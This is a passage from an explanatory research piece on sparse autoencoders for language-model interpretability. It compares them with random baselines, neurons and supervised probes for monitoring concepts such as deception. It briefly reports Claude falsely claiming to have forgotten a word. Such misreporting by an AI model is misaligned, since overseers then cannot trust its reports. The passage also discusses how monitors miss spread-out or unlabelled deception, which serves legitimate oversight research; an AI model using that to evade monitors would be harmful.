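Training also included a penalty on latents that fire very often. Smith and colleagues had explained why this might help. An ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the average frequency of all latents, so it is the same for two latents that each fire on 5% of tokens as for one that fires on 10% and one that never fires. In both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, some latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tend to be hard to interpret. They also use up the budget. If ten latents fire on nearly every token, a TopK SAE with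 k = 32 has only 22 places left for other latents.

Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency f:

penalty ∝ f + f²/f₀

With f₀ = 0.1, the penalty is 10% larger than the ordinary one for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, and six times as large for one that fires on half of all tokens. This removed most of the very frequent latents and barely affected rare ones, but slightly worsened reconstruction. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether it was a real improvement. Some frequent latents may represent something important that nobody has understood yet, and the penalty may only split others into several latents that are just as hard to interpret.

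Gemma Scope 2 also used a quadratic penalty on L0. If this is the penalty Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed for reaching a chosen L0, its JumpReLU autoencoders may still partly rely on TopK's assumption that every token contains the same number of concepts.

### Random directions and readable neurons

Two lines of work from 2026 question whether SAEs are needed at all. In one, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they kept the latents' directions or activation patterns random. On real activations, the random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained SAEs.

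A latent with a plausible description and a good probing score isn't strong evidence that training found one of the model's own concepts. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any label. This makes many comparisons between selection rules less convincing, since the gaps between rules are often no larger than the gap between a trained SAE and a random one. A researcher who finds a promising "deception" latent should check that the best latent from a random SAE of the same size does clearly worse.

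The other challenge comes from research on neurons, the units inside a model's layers that compute values and add them to the residual stream. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this view is mostly wrong and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

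If this holds widely, researchers could read many concepts from neurons without training a dictionary or choosing a sparsity budget. The finding partly conflicts with that of Templeton and colleagues, who found randomly chosen latents in Claude 3 Sonnet much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. They didn't interpret positive and negative activations separately, which might explain part of the difference.

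A neuron with one clear role could help avoid false alarms, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent misses, because a concept such as deception may be spread over hundreds of neurons, each with a clear but narrow role. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the latents in the smallest Claude SAE had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in earlier layers. Some of those latents may be artefacts of SAE training, but others may be concepts that the model represents only across many neurons.

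### Finding unknown concepts and monitoring known ones

For monitoring a known concept, a supervised probe is the best-supported choice. It makes no assumption about how many concepts a token contains, but it needs labelled examples of the behaviour itself, such as unsafe responses rather than harmful requests, and a cutoff chosen for realistic base rates. An SAE can still help by exposing accidental patterns in the training data before anyone relies on the probe.

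A developer who has to monitor with latents should combine several of them and set the alarm cutoff separately from the SAE's own cutoff. A fairly large sparsity budget makes sense here, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that, among the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, those with a higher L0 gave better probes.

SAEs are more useful when the aim is discovery, because nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although it can't. Among the latents active just before its answer, they found one for internal conflict. When they raised that latent's activation, Claude repeated the word and admitted that it couldn't forget it. They say they might not have predicted that such a latent would be involved.

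SAEs may also need fewer examples. For several concepts, Templeton and colleagues computed the difference between the model's activations on the few positive and negative examples they had used to find a latent. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the latent had succeeded. But this was a weak probe, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for SAEs at classification even with very few examples.

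For discovery, missing or badly divided concepts matter more than false alarms, because a person will inspect each candidate but won't know to look for a concept that never appears as one. This favours a wide dictionary trained with a hierarchical loss, which helps general concepts keep their own latents. It also favours an adaptive sparsity rule, which can use more latents on tokens that carry many concepts. JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, the combination in Gemma Scope 2, fits best. Training a second SAE with a different sparsity rule would be a useful check.

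The hardest case lies between discovery and monitoring, when people know what they want to detect but have no reliable way to label it. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues gives the example of a model that reports what it believes versus one that reports what it thinks the user believes. If the user is usually right, the two give nearly the same answers, and a supervised probe could learn either. An SAE might provide separate latents for the two without labels, but a researcher would still have to identify them. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss, and this kind of deception is one of those failures.
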